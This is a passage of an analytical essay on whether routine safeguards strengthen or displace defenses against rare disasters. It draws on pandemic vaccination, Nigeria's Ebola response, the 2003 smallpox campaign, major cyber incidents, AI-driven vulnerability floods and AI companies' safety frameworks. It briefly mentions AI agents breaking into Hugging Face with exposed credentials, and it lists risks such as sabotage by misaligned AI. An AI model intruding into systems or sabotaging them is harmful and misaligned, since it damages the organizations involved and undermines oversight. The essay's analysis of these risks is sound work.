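During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) offered donated vaccine to 97 countries, most of them poor. To receive it, a government had to request it, sign an agreement with WHO and submit a plan for distributing it. *Does having a seasonal influenza program facilitate pandemic preparedness?* (Porter, Goldin and colleagues, 2020) compared the 23 countries that already had a seasonal influenza program with the 74 that didn't.

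After adjustment for national income and WHO's priority list, countries with a program submitted their plans at 1.9 times the rate of countries without one and received vaccine at 2.4 times the rate. The advantage was mostly in speed, since vaccine eventually reached 87% of the countries with a program and 77% of those without.

Part of the explanation seems to be that regulators in countries with a program had dealt with influenza vaccine before. Where records exist, regulators delayed the pandemic vaccine in 6 of 21 such countries and in 41 of 63 without a program. Common causes of delay were unfamiliarity with influenza vaccine and the lack of an emergency approval procedure.

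Another explanation is that richer countries have better health systems, which run influenza programs and also handle pandemics well. Only 2 of the 40 low-income countries had a program. Porter and colleagues adjusted for broad income groups, but they tested each predictor separately. A national influenza laboratory or a system for monitoring vaccine side effects predicted a prompt plan about as well as a program did. A competent health ministry may have all three, and it might have submitted its plan quickly even without the program.

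A preliminary analysis suggests that general competence may not explain everything. Countries that vaccinated children against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis, were no quicker than others, although we might expect them to be if competence were the full explanation. However, the data were limited, and a Hib program may be a poor sign of a strong health system because outside donors help poor countries buy many childhood vaccines but not influenza vaccine.

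Porter and colleagues also couldn't measure whether the programs led to more vaccinations or fewer deaths. WHO had no vaccine to send until more than seven months after declaring the pandemic, so all the donated vaccine arrived after the first global peak. Quick paperwork therefore can't have saved many lives during that wave.

COVID-19 allowed a similar comparison with a better outcome measure. In *Health Worker Influenza Vaccination Programs*, McCarron, Griffin and colleagues (2026) studied 60 low- and middle-income countries, 24 of which had vaccinated health workers against influenza for at least two years before 2019.

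| | With an influenza program (24 countries) | Without (36 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Average COVID-19 vaccination coverage after 12 months | 46% | 25% |
| Had started COVID-19 vaccination by January 2021 | 25% | 8% |
| Median GDP per person in 2019 | $4,555 | $1,390 |
| Number of low-income countries | 0 | 14 |
| Number of African countries | 0 | 24 |

Coverage was about 1.8 times as high in countries with a program as in those without one. The paper's figure of 2.5 times is a ratio of odds. The averages in the table aren't adjusted for wealth. McCarron and colleagues say the association persisted when they accounted for GDP and the strength of other vaccination programs, but adjustment can do little to correct for such differences when the two groups overlap so little. They found no significant difference among upper-middle-income countries, though only 3 of those 18 countries lacked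 a program.

Interviews in 16 of the countries give mixed evidence about how the programs might have helped. In countries with a program, 5% of senior staff at health facilities reported too little cold storage for COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 24% elsewhere. But 49% of staff in countries without a mature program said they had reused influenza vaccination tools, compared with 19% in countries with one. If reuse explained the difference in coverage, we would expect the opposite.

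Goldin, Moen and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Assessing the relationship between existing childhood, adolescent and adult immunization programmes*, which considers several national characteristics together. After adjusting for income group, they found that countries with a mature influenza program had higher COVID-19 vaccination coverage at the end of 2021 and throughout 2022. Trust in government also predicted coverage and may make people more willing to accept both vaccines. According to the review *Seasonal Influenza Vaccination Programs in the Americas*, assessments of this kind found no similar advantage from mature childhood programs.

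Influenza programs probably did help, since their advantage appears in two pandemics and seems to reflect more than wealth or vaccination in general. The true effect is likely smaller than the raw differences. The three studies aren't fully independent, because Goldin and Moen worked on all of them.

### Nigeria borrows its polio program

On July 20, 2014, a man infected with Ebola in Liberia flew into Lagos, a city of 21 million people. A private hospital first treated him for malaria, then suspected Ebola and isolated him. Three days after he landed, Nigerian officials opened an emergency center to run the response (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014, *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*).

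They could move this fast because Nigeria had opened a similar center for polio in October 2012. Polio was then a regular problem in the country, with 122 wild-virus cases that year. The polio center put government departments, United Nations agencies and private groups under one manager, with shared figures and a named person responsible for each task.

The polio center's deputy manager took charge of the Ebola response and brought several of its staff. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes what else the response reused from the polio program. Workers who normally searched communities for paralyzed children now searched for people who had had contact with Ebola patients. They recorded their visits on mobile phones, using a method adapted from Nigeria's tracking of polio vaccination teams. Polio logisticians managed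 the vehicles, and staff used to persuading families to accept the polio vaccine persuaded reluctant contacts to cooperate.

Contact tracers in Nigeria followed 894 people and made about 18,500 in-person visits. The country had 20 Ebola cases and 8 deaths, and WHO declared it free of the disease on October 20. At the start of October, the National Biosurveillance Integration Center (2014), a US government body, put the number of cases at 1,157 in Guinea, 2,304 in Sierra Leone and 3,696 in Liberia.

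The polio center doesn't explain all of that difference. Ebola had been spreading in Guinea since December 2013, while Nigeria's outbreak began with one traveler whom doctors isolated within days. Senegal had only one case by October 1, and it had no polio emergency center, since the global polio program had opened them only in Nigeria, Pakistan and, later, Afghanistan. Still, Nigeria's response stopped a chain of infection that had spread from the first patient through three generations of patients and reached a second city, Port Harcourt.

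Both accounts come largely from people at the organizations that ran the response, who had reason to be proud of it. But they also describe openly what the polio program couldn't supply. Money reached the center slowly, so Lagos State and outside partners paid for the early work. Officials had trouble opening an isolation ward because health workers were untrained in Ebola care and unwilling to provide it. Vaz and colleagues call the running costs "prohibitive" for places without ready resources.

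Lending staff to Nigeria's Ebola response doesn't seem to have set back polio work. WHO moved 25 polio workers from other states and used all five of its polio staff in Lagos. Yet Nigeria's last known case of wild polio in 2014 began on July 24, and *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication (2015)* reports no more in the following year. However, *The role of polio emergency operations centers* notes that in 2016 investigators found the virus had been spreading undetected, which makes the lack of reported cases less reassuring. Neither report links the undetected spread to the Ebola response.

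### When preparation displaces routine work

Public health also has good evidence of displacement, but mostly in the opposite direction from the worry that everyday safeguards displace defenses against rare catastrophes. Preparing for a rare event takes staff and money from routine work, or from preparation for other rare events.

The clearest case is the American smallpox vaccination campaign of 2003. Smallpox no longer existed in nature, but after the attacks of 2001 the government feared that terrorists might release it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention planned to vaccinate 500,000 health workers in 30 days, then up to 10 million other workers. According to GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a report by congressional auditors, only 31,297 people had received the vaccine after ten weeks. Many health workers were weighing the vaccine's known risk against an unknown risk of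 a terrorist attack.

The CDC expected health departments to pay for the campaign out of their existing bioterrorism grants, but on average they had only 7% of that money left uncommitted. The CDC's director had put the basic cost of giving the vaccine at $13 per person. Local agencies estimated that the whole process, from planning to follow-up, cost $204 per person on average. For 500,000 people, the totals would be $6.5 million and $102 million.

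In a survey by the national association of local health departments, 79% of respondents said smallpox work was hurting their other preparations for bioterrorism. About 53% said that smallpox and other bioterrorism work had taken resources from services such as childhood vaccination. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* gives examples, including canceled family planning clinics and cuts to tobacco control. One county had to fight a tuberculosis outbreak during the smallpox campaign and budget cuts.

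These surveys are probably better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The departments wanted more money from Washington, and the published figures don't show how many children missed a vaccination. Another survey by the same association, with 718 respondents, produced lower figures. Infection Control Today's *NACCHO official says unfunded smallpox vaccination program hurts readiness* reports that 58% saw harm to other bioterrorism work and 35% to other health programs.

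The campaign may not have provided much protection. By the end of 2004 fewer than 40,000 people had received the vaccine, and the National Academies committee found too little evidence that the country could handle a smallpox attack. It thought the number of vaccinations had become a substitute for preparedness. This resembles the drift towards measurable tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, except that this one happened in a program meant to prevent a catastrophe. When monkeypox broke out in the United States in 2003, the CDC didn't hear about it for 13 days.

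Rules meant to prevent bioterrorism have also made some defensive research more expensive. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 restricted who could work with "select agents", a government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and added many procedures. In 2010, Dias, Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that they found the number of anthrax papers published per $1 million of funding fell from 17 to 3.

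The laws may not have caused the whole increase. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* points out that the government also increased funding for this research, and that the total number of papers rose. A sudden increase in funding often pays for new laboratories and staff that take years to produce results. The researchers used *Klebsiella*, another bacterium, as a control, which helps to rule out changes across microbiology but may not rule out the effects of extra funding concentrated on pathogens likely to be used as weapons.

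The study also can't show whether the rules prevented a theft or an attack. Its result fits a warning from Casadevall and Relman, described in the review *Pathogen Security*, that such policies could hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable. Here two defenses against the same rare event, neither of them part of routine health care, interfere with each other, much as an AI filter for biological misuse can block a vaccine researcher.

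None of these cases shows routine work weakening preparation for a rare outbreak, perhaps partly because such an effect would be hard to see. Patients notice at once if a smallpox campaign closes their family planning clinic, but if the clinic keeps a nurse who would otherwise have helped write an outbreak plan, nobody may notice until there is an outbreak.

### What separates the cases

Three conditions might explain why Nigeria's polio program helped while the smallpox campaign did damage: staff and facilities that can handle both routine work and outbreaks, money tied to a single disease, and practice under real workloads. A few cases with known outcomes can't prove that any condition was decisive, but they fit some better than others.

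Most of the benefits require shared staff, but sharing staff also makes displacement possible. *Meningococcal vaccine introduction in Mali through mass campaigns* reports that 12 of 18 health facilities apparently stopped routine vaccination during a ten-day campaign against meningitis. One of the others carried on as usual only because Médecins Sans Frontières ran the campaign there with its own staff. The review *Comparison of school based and supplemental vaccination strategies* reports that the number of children vaccinated fell by more than 70% during the Malian campaign. A three-week measles campaign in South Africa reduced the number of children weighed at clinics by only 8%, and a two-day campaign in Rwanda had no effect on routine vaccination.

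Spare capacity seems to matter as much as shared skills. Nigeria could bring in polio workers from states without Ebola, and it needed them for only three months. Clinics in South Africa's Free State had no spare staff during COVID-19. A manager quoted in *The Uptake of and Access to Expanded Program for Immunization Services* describes facilities with only two professional nurses on duty, one of whom had to test for COVID-19 while looking after mothers, children and chronically ill patients.

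Factories can also serve both purposes. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* explains that manufacturers can switch from seasonal to pandemic influenza vaccine, so yearly demand for seasonal vaccine determines how much capacity is ready when a pandemic starts. A country that buys more seasonal vaccine helps pay for that capacity, even if it isn't trying to prepare for a pandemic.

Single-disease funding does not by itself explain why a campaign displaces other defenses. The smallpox campaign made departments divert general bioterrorism funds to a single threat, but Nigeria's polio center, which also existed to fight one disease, was very useful against another. The difference was that Nigerian managers could lend out the staff that polio money had paid for, while American departments had to meet a new target without enough new money. Congress provided $100 million in April 2003, after the campaign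 had started, but the National Academies committee couldn't tell how far this relieved the departments.

The case that routine work prepares health systems for rare outbreaks is stronger. Nigeria's polio center had been running for 21 months when Ebola arrived, and influenza programs had given regulators experience with a similar vaccine. The United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and when it resumed vaccinating, hospitals waited more than three weeks for the CDC's system for tracking bad reactions.

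But practice helps mainly with the tasks people have practiced. Nigeria's polio workers knew how to find and follow people, which is most of what contact tracing requires, but polio work gave no one practice in nursing Ebola patients. Running an annual influenza program likewise doesn't prepare a poor country to obtain vaccine when richer countries are buying up the supply, as they did during COVID-19. After the Ebola outbreak, Nigeria trained health officials and laboratory scientists in the states that had escaped it, and expected every state to write its own response plan and choose a site for a treatment center.

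## Cybersecurity records: routine patching and large-scale failure

Security staff routinely patch software, which works a little like vaccination. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maker issues a patch that removes it, and every user has to install the patch. Most patches protect against ordinary thieves, but occasionally one would also stop an attack that hits thousands of organizations on the same day. No such attack has killed people on the scale of a pandemic, but several have cost billions of dollars, and investigators know in detail how they happened.

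### WannaCry and NotPetya

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft patched a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed to exploit the flaw. On May 12, a program called WannaCry began using the tool to copy itself from one unpatched computer to the next, locking files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and estimates of the losses range from $4 billion to $8 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

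In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and cost the health service an estimated £92 million. A patch that protected computers from this method of infection had been available for 59 days. The service's technology agency had told hospitals in March and again in April to install it.

Patching also protects other people's computers by slowing an attack. Suppose infections double every hour, so that one infected computer becomes 256 in eight hours. If owners have patched half of the vulnerable computers, a program that tries addresses at random finds victims half as often. Infections then double every two hours and reach only 16 after eight hours. Slowing WannaCry mattered because a British researcher found a way to switch it off within hours. WannaCry is a clear case of a large and unusual failure that routine work could have prevented.

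NotPetya struck on June 27, six weeks later. Its makers, whom several governments identified as Russian military hackers, had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a tax program widely used in Ukraine, and hidden their code in its updates. Customers who promptly installed the updates also installed NotPetya. Inside a company's network, NotPetya used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could endanger many patched ones.

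The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. It recovered its directory of users and machines only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one copy before the attack reached it.

Patching alone was a poor defense against NotPetya, but other routine measures would have helped, such as keeping backups offline, separating networks and limiting the number of passwords that open every machine. These measures also help against common ransomware. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also relied on exposed credentials, and patching doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password.

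### When the protection fails everywhere at once

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where it can monitor nearly everything but where an error can halt the whole machine. Between new versions of the program, CrowdStrike sends out small data files describing new methods of attack. On July 19, 2024, it sent one meant to detect the misuse of named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to pass data to one another and that common hacking tools use to receive commands.

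The rules in these files could refer to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon, the program on customers' computers, supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the last item, so Falcon never tried to read it. The July file required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read a 21st item, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and staff often had to delete the file by hand.

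CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected about 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

Four earlier files of this type had worked, and CrowdStrike relied on that record and on an automatic checker that was itself faulty. The mismatch had been there all along, but CrowdStrike, like the managers in Dillon and Tinsley's research on near misses, had reason to feel safe.

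Staged release, in which a company sends an update to a small share of its customers and checks for problems before sending it to more, would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Loading the file on one ordinary test machine would very probably have exposed the error before release. Customers could already delay new versions of Falcon, but that setting didn't apply to the data files. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for those files.

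Waiting leaves the other 99% without the new protection for that hour. The delay matters little for a rule about familiar hacking tools, but it could matter a lot during an outbreak as fast as WannaCry.

| | WannaCry | NotPetya | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 12, 2017 | June 27, 2017 | July 19, 2024 |
| Cause | Attack on an unpatched flaw | Attack hidden in a tax program's update | Mistake in a security update |
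| Scale | Over 200,000 computers | Companies in more than 60 countries | About 8.5 million computers |
| Estimated losses | $4–8 billion | About $10 billion | $5.4 billion for large American companies alone |
| Effect of updating promptly | Prevented infection | Let the attack in | Caused the crash |

A widely used safeguard can make each customer safer and still create a new way for all of them to fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 2% chance of a serious computer failure in a year, for unrelated reasons. On average 20 fail each year, and there is practically no chance that all of them fail on the same day. They all buy a security product that halves the individual risk but has a 0.1% chance each year of crashing every hospital's computers at once. The average falls to 11 failures a year, 10 separate ones and 1 from the shared risk, so every hospital is right to buy it. But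 the chance that all 1,000 fail at once, leaving none able to send patients to a neighbor, rises from practically zero to 1 in 1,000 each year.

In the two-part model, this is a positive k unrelated to budgets or attention. This k grows with the product's market share, which individual customers have little reason to consider. An AI company that changes a content filter for all its customers at once runs a similar risk, because one mistake could let the same dangerous request through everywhere.

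### More flaws than people can fix

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. Each publicly recorded flaw gets an entry, known as a CVE, in a shared catalog. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13. Another count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches that use AI.

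Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and KIberblick reports that this share has stayed stable. Because the total is growing, the same share means more exploited flaws, about 670 for 2025 and about 1,400 for 2026. Google's analysts count far fewer but also see an increase, from 127 in the whole of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. They also found that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and attack the flaws that the patches reveal. A patch may therefore put organizations that are slow to install it in more danger than before.

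Microsoft's October update fixed 1,413 flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*), more than the company fixed in all of 2020, the previous record year. September's total of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal monthly load (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft rated at least 78 of the October flaws critical, and attackers were known to be exploiting only one. Because Microsoft bundles its fixes, installing 1,400 doesn't take ten times as long as installing 140. But customers have more to test in a larger bundle, and more changes that could break something.

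The people who maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, have a harder job because they have to write the fixes, and many of them are volunteers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used the company's models to search such software for flaws, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what it has reported. The table shows figures from VulnCheck's November review of the ledger, as they appear in Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

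| Findings on November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Ledger entries marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity calls this "a staggering failure". He points out that between September and November the models produced 11,813 new findings while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

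The comparison is too harsh in some respects. Most of the 37,966 findings are unchecked guesses, and outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The ledger also seems to miss many repairs. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) listed 629 patched flaws on its dashboard, almost three times the ledger's figure, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

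Even the more favorable figures show a growing backlog. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, the totals were 5,087 and 629. Over those months, maintainers received about 149 reports a week from Anthropic alone and patched about 23. The number of unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

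### Curl stops paying for reports

A small team maintains curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The team began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019 and eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In 2025 fewer than one report in 20 described a real vulnerability, partly because people were sending in plausible nonsense written by AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for such submissions, but the project still accepted reports.

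A bug bounty is an everyday safeguard meant to attract people who find flaws, but reading nonsense reports had begun to take time away from repairing real flaws. Ending payments may also discourage skilled researchers who need the money, and it doesn't stop reports from companies that weren't seeking a reward.

In November, Stenberg said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered by VulnCheck, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real, and nine awaited a decision. So about a quarter of the 25 decided reports were real, which is far better than one in 20, but all six were of low severity.

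VulnCheck argues that these results cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are valid, but the two figures may measure different things. Anthropic's rate covers only findings that outside experts have reviewed. Its OSS Scanner sends reports that no person has checked to maintainers who sign up, and leaves the checking to them. VulnCheck presents the curl reports as output of the scanner, which would explain much of the difference. Anthropic introduced the scanner because its own staff couldn't keep up. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company says it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000 by hand.

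### How a queue delays the critical fix

A small example shows why this matters for severe failures. Suppose a team can fix 10 flaws a week and used to receive 10 reports a week, with 20 waiting. A report of a critical flaw would wait two weeks. Then AI doubles the number of reports to 20 a week while the team stays the same size. The queue grows by 10 a week, so after 26 weeks it holds

20 + (26 × 10) = 280 reports.

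If the team handles reports in the order they come in, a critical report that arrives now will wait 28 weeks, even though the team has fixed as many flaws as ever and nobody has decided to neglect it.

Now suppose the team ranks new reports by danger, and that sorting a week's 20 reports takes as long as fixing one flaw. The team then fixes nine flaws a week instead of 10, so the queue grows slightly faster. But if one report in 20 is critical, the team receives about one critical report a week and can fix that flaw first. The wait for the most dangerous flaws falls from more than six months to a few days.

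Ranking flaws depends on good judgment. While reports arrive faster than the team can fix them, the lowest-ranked flaws never get fixed, so a severe flaw mistaken for a minor one could wait forever. A severity score alone is also a poor guide. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to consider whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed, and how much an attack would damage the business. A moderate flaw in a program that every hospital uses may deserve attention before a critical one in a program that hardly anyone uses.

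People who find flaws also set deadlines, after which they publish the details whether or not a patch exists. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) lowers the company's usual limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Under the 30-day limit, the critical flaw at the back of the unsorted queue would become public about 24 weeks before the team fixed it. Anthropic says the old limit relied on flaws staying secret for months, but that different models increasingly find the same ones. Withholding the details does little good if an attacker's model has already found the flaw, and a deadline may push maintainers to fix the worst flaws first.

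The company acknowledges that the change may increase pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch with its reports where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports at once. It will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure. That exception matters most for preventing catastrophes, because a power company can't restart its control systems every time someone finds a bug.

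### The outages of November 2026

Hurried repairs can cause new failures. In November 2026, several well-known systems broke down within about a week. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on November 11, and other faults hit JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. People on social media suspected a common cause, but *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system in a separate event.

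The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe the wider problem as a race to repair flaws that AI has found. They say these repairs can cause new glitches, but they don't blame the race for every outage. The other outages appeared to come from a mix of routine updates, patches and ordinary malfunctions, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

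One officially attributed case shows that patching can disrupt an important system, as a CrowdStrike security update had already done. It isn't evidence that AI-driven patching has made outages more common. Large systems failed before 2026 too, and five well-known failures attract more attention when they happen in one week than when they are spread over a year. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many updates organizations installed in 2025 and 2026 and how many of those caused outages.

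### Getting to the severe flaws first

Defenders of AI-assisted searching reply that it finds severe flaws as well as trivial ones before attackers do. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best example, reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. In another case, a model found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites, so a fake bank site could have looked legitimate. Anthropic reports that the flaw now has a patch.

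Garrity objects that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs he traced to Anthropic, and infers that the findings are of little use to attackers. The low number could equally reflect successful patching, since a flaw that everyone patches in time also goes unexploited. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking security experts to judge how useful each flaw would have been to an attacker before the patch, without telling them who found it.

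Maintainers can also shorten the queue by removing code that attackers can reach, which security researchers call reducing the attack surface. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Claude flagged 493 issues in 25 open-source projects while doing this kind of work, and that the researcher Halvar Flake called the approach "the one thing that reliably works". WannaCry supports that view. It spread through an outdated version of Windows file sharing that Microsoft had urged customers to stop using the year before. Switching that version off protected customers from WannaCry's spread even without the patch, and from any undiscovered flaws in the same code.

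Repairs can also go much faster when a well-funded company controls its own software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports almost 30 times as many fixes in Anthropic's own systems as the 629 patches in outside projects. Many of the internal issues may have been trivial, so the totals aren't equivalent. But Anthropic can assign paid engineers to its backlog, while the maintainer of a small open-source library may have only a few free evenings a month. Paying more people to check reports and write patches for widely shared software would probably do more to prevent another WannaCry than finding the next 10,000 flaws.

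## How companies and lawmakers divide their effort

Companies and governments weigh safety work against everything else they could spend money on. If safeguards against common harms displace defenses against rare catastrophes, a company that does well at one might do badly at the other.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough check. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies in six areas and averaged their grades. The table shows three of those areas. Existential safety here means preparing to keep control of far more capable AI.

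| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The three companies with the best grades on current harms also have the best grades on existential safety. The institute doesn't publish a correlation between the two sets of grades, but it is about 0.75 when calculated from the institute's point scale, on which an F is worth 0, a D+ 1.3 and a B- 2.7. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

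That figure rests on three companies. The other six all got an F for existential safety, although their grades on current harms ranged from F to C-, so we can't tell from them how the two grades vary together. Luck is a poor explanation, because if the grades were unrelated, the same three companies would have only a 1 in 84 chance of leading on both. But they could lead on both for other reasons, even if neither kind of safeguard helps the other.

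Differences in funding are one reason that comparing companies can hide displacement. Suppose one company has 200 safety staff and another has 20, and each puts half of them on frequent harms and half on catastrophes. The larger company will probably do better at both. A comparison between companies would therefore show a strong positive correlation between performance on the two, even though within each company every person who moves to the fraud team leaves the catastrophe team one person short.

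The grading itself is another. The same seven people graded both areas, and a good impression in one may have carried over to the other. They also had to rely largely on what companies disclose. Grades for information sharing correlate at 0.97 with those for existential safety and at 0.79 with those for current harms. After adjusting for information sharing, the correlation between current harms and existential safety falls to about −0.1. The adjustment is crude with only nine companies, but the drop is what we would expect if the panel gave better grades to companies that published more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that four companies didn't answer the institute's survey, and all four got an F for existential safety.

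The two areas also overlap. The Future of Life Institute cites Anthropic's weapons filters as a constructive attempt at existential safety, though the filters guard against human attackers. The panel treated military contracts as a current harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades are expert opinions about companies and don't measure how safely a model performs in use. Mistral objects that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add their own controls.

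The grades are therefore weak evidence against the idea that everyday safeguards severely displace defenses against rare catastrophes, and almost no evidence that they strengthen those defenses. Tracking each company over time would control for differences in wealth between companies, but the institute has published only four editions since 2024, and the list of companies has changed.

### Where the companies draw the line

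The frontier safety frameworks are better evidence of how companies intend to divide the work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". It seems to have worried that common harms would otherwise compete for that attention, and separated the two much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would separate tasks that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure.

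A danger must also pass five tests before OpenAI tracks it closely. It must be plausible, measurable and potentially severe. It must be something people couldn't already do without advanced AI, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Ordinary fraud would fail the fourth test because people already committed it before AI.

In April 2025 OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria either and removed it from the framework. It would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of people who used those products to spread propaganda. According to Fortune (2025), the new version divided experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories.

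Google did the opposite five months later, when Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google calls this threshold exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) links it to research that randomly assigned people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or no AI, and then measured changes in their attitudes and behavior. An experiment like this could help a company understand both a scammer's chatbot and a campaign to swing an election.

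Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's policies. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law and published in May 2026, lists manipulation among four kinds of risk. But OpenAI sets no levels of danger for it and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

| Policy | What counts as severe | Main dangers covered | Manipulation |
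|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Removed in April 2025 |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Included, without levels |
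| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | No threshold |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | No fixed number | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Exploratory threshold |

So the law got OpenAI to write a policy for a danger it had dropped, and for disasters far below its own threshold. Google has also lowered its threshold by adding "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as an improvement but criticizes the new governance section as thin.

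The distinction between the two kinds of harm mainly determines which dangers a company tests for and who has to approve a release. The safeguards often protect against both. Google's list of measures against severe misuse includes moderating accounts, checking identities and fixing jailbreaks, all of which also work against ordinary criminals. Anthropic suggests that developers may defend against weapons misuse partly by quickly detecting and acting on breaches of their usage policies, which also prohibit fraud.

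OpenAI (2025) wrote that its platform safety staff monitor how customers use its models, act against misuse and pass on what they learn to the safety teams that work on models before release. This is a sensible way to turn everyday work into better defenses, but having a formal channel isn't enough. The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in didn't reach the people who could have understood them.

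### Policies without guarantees

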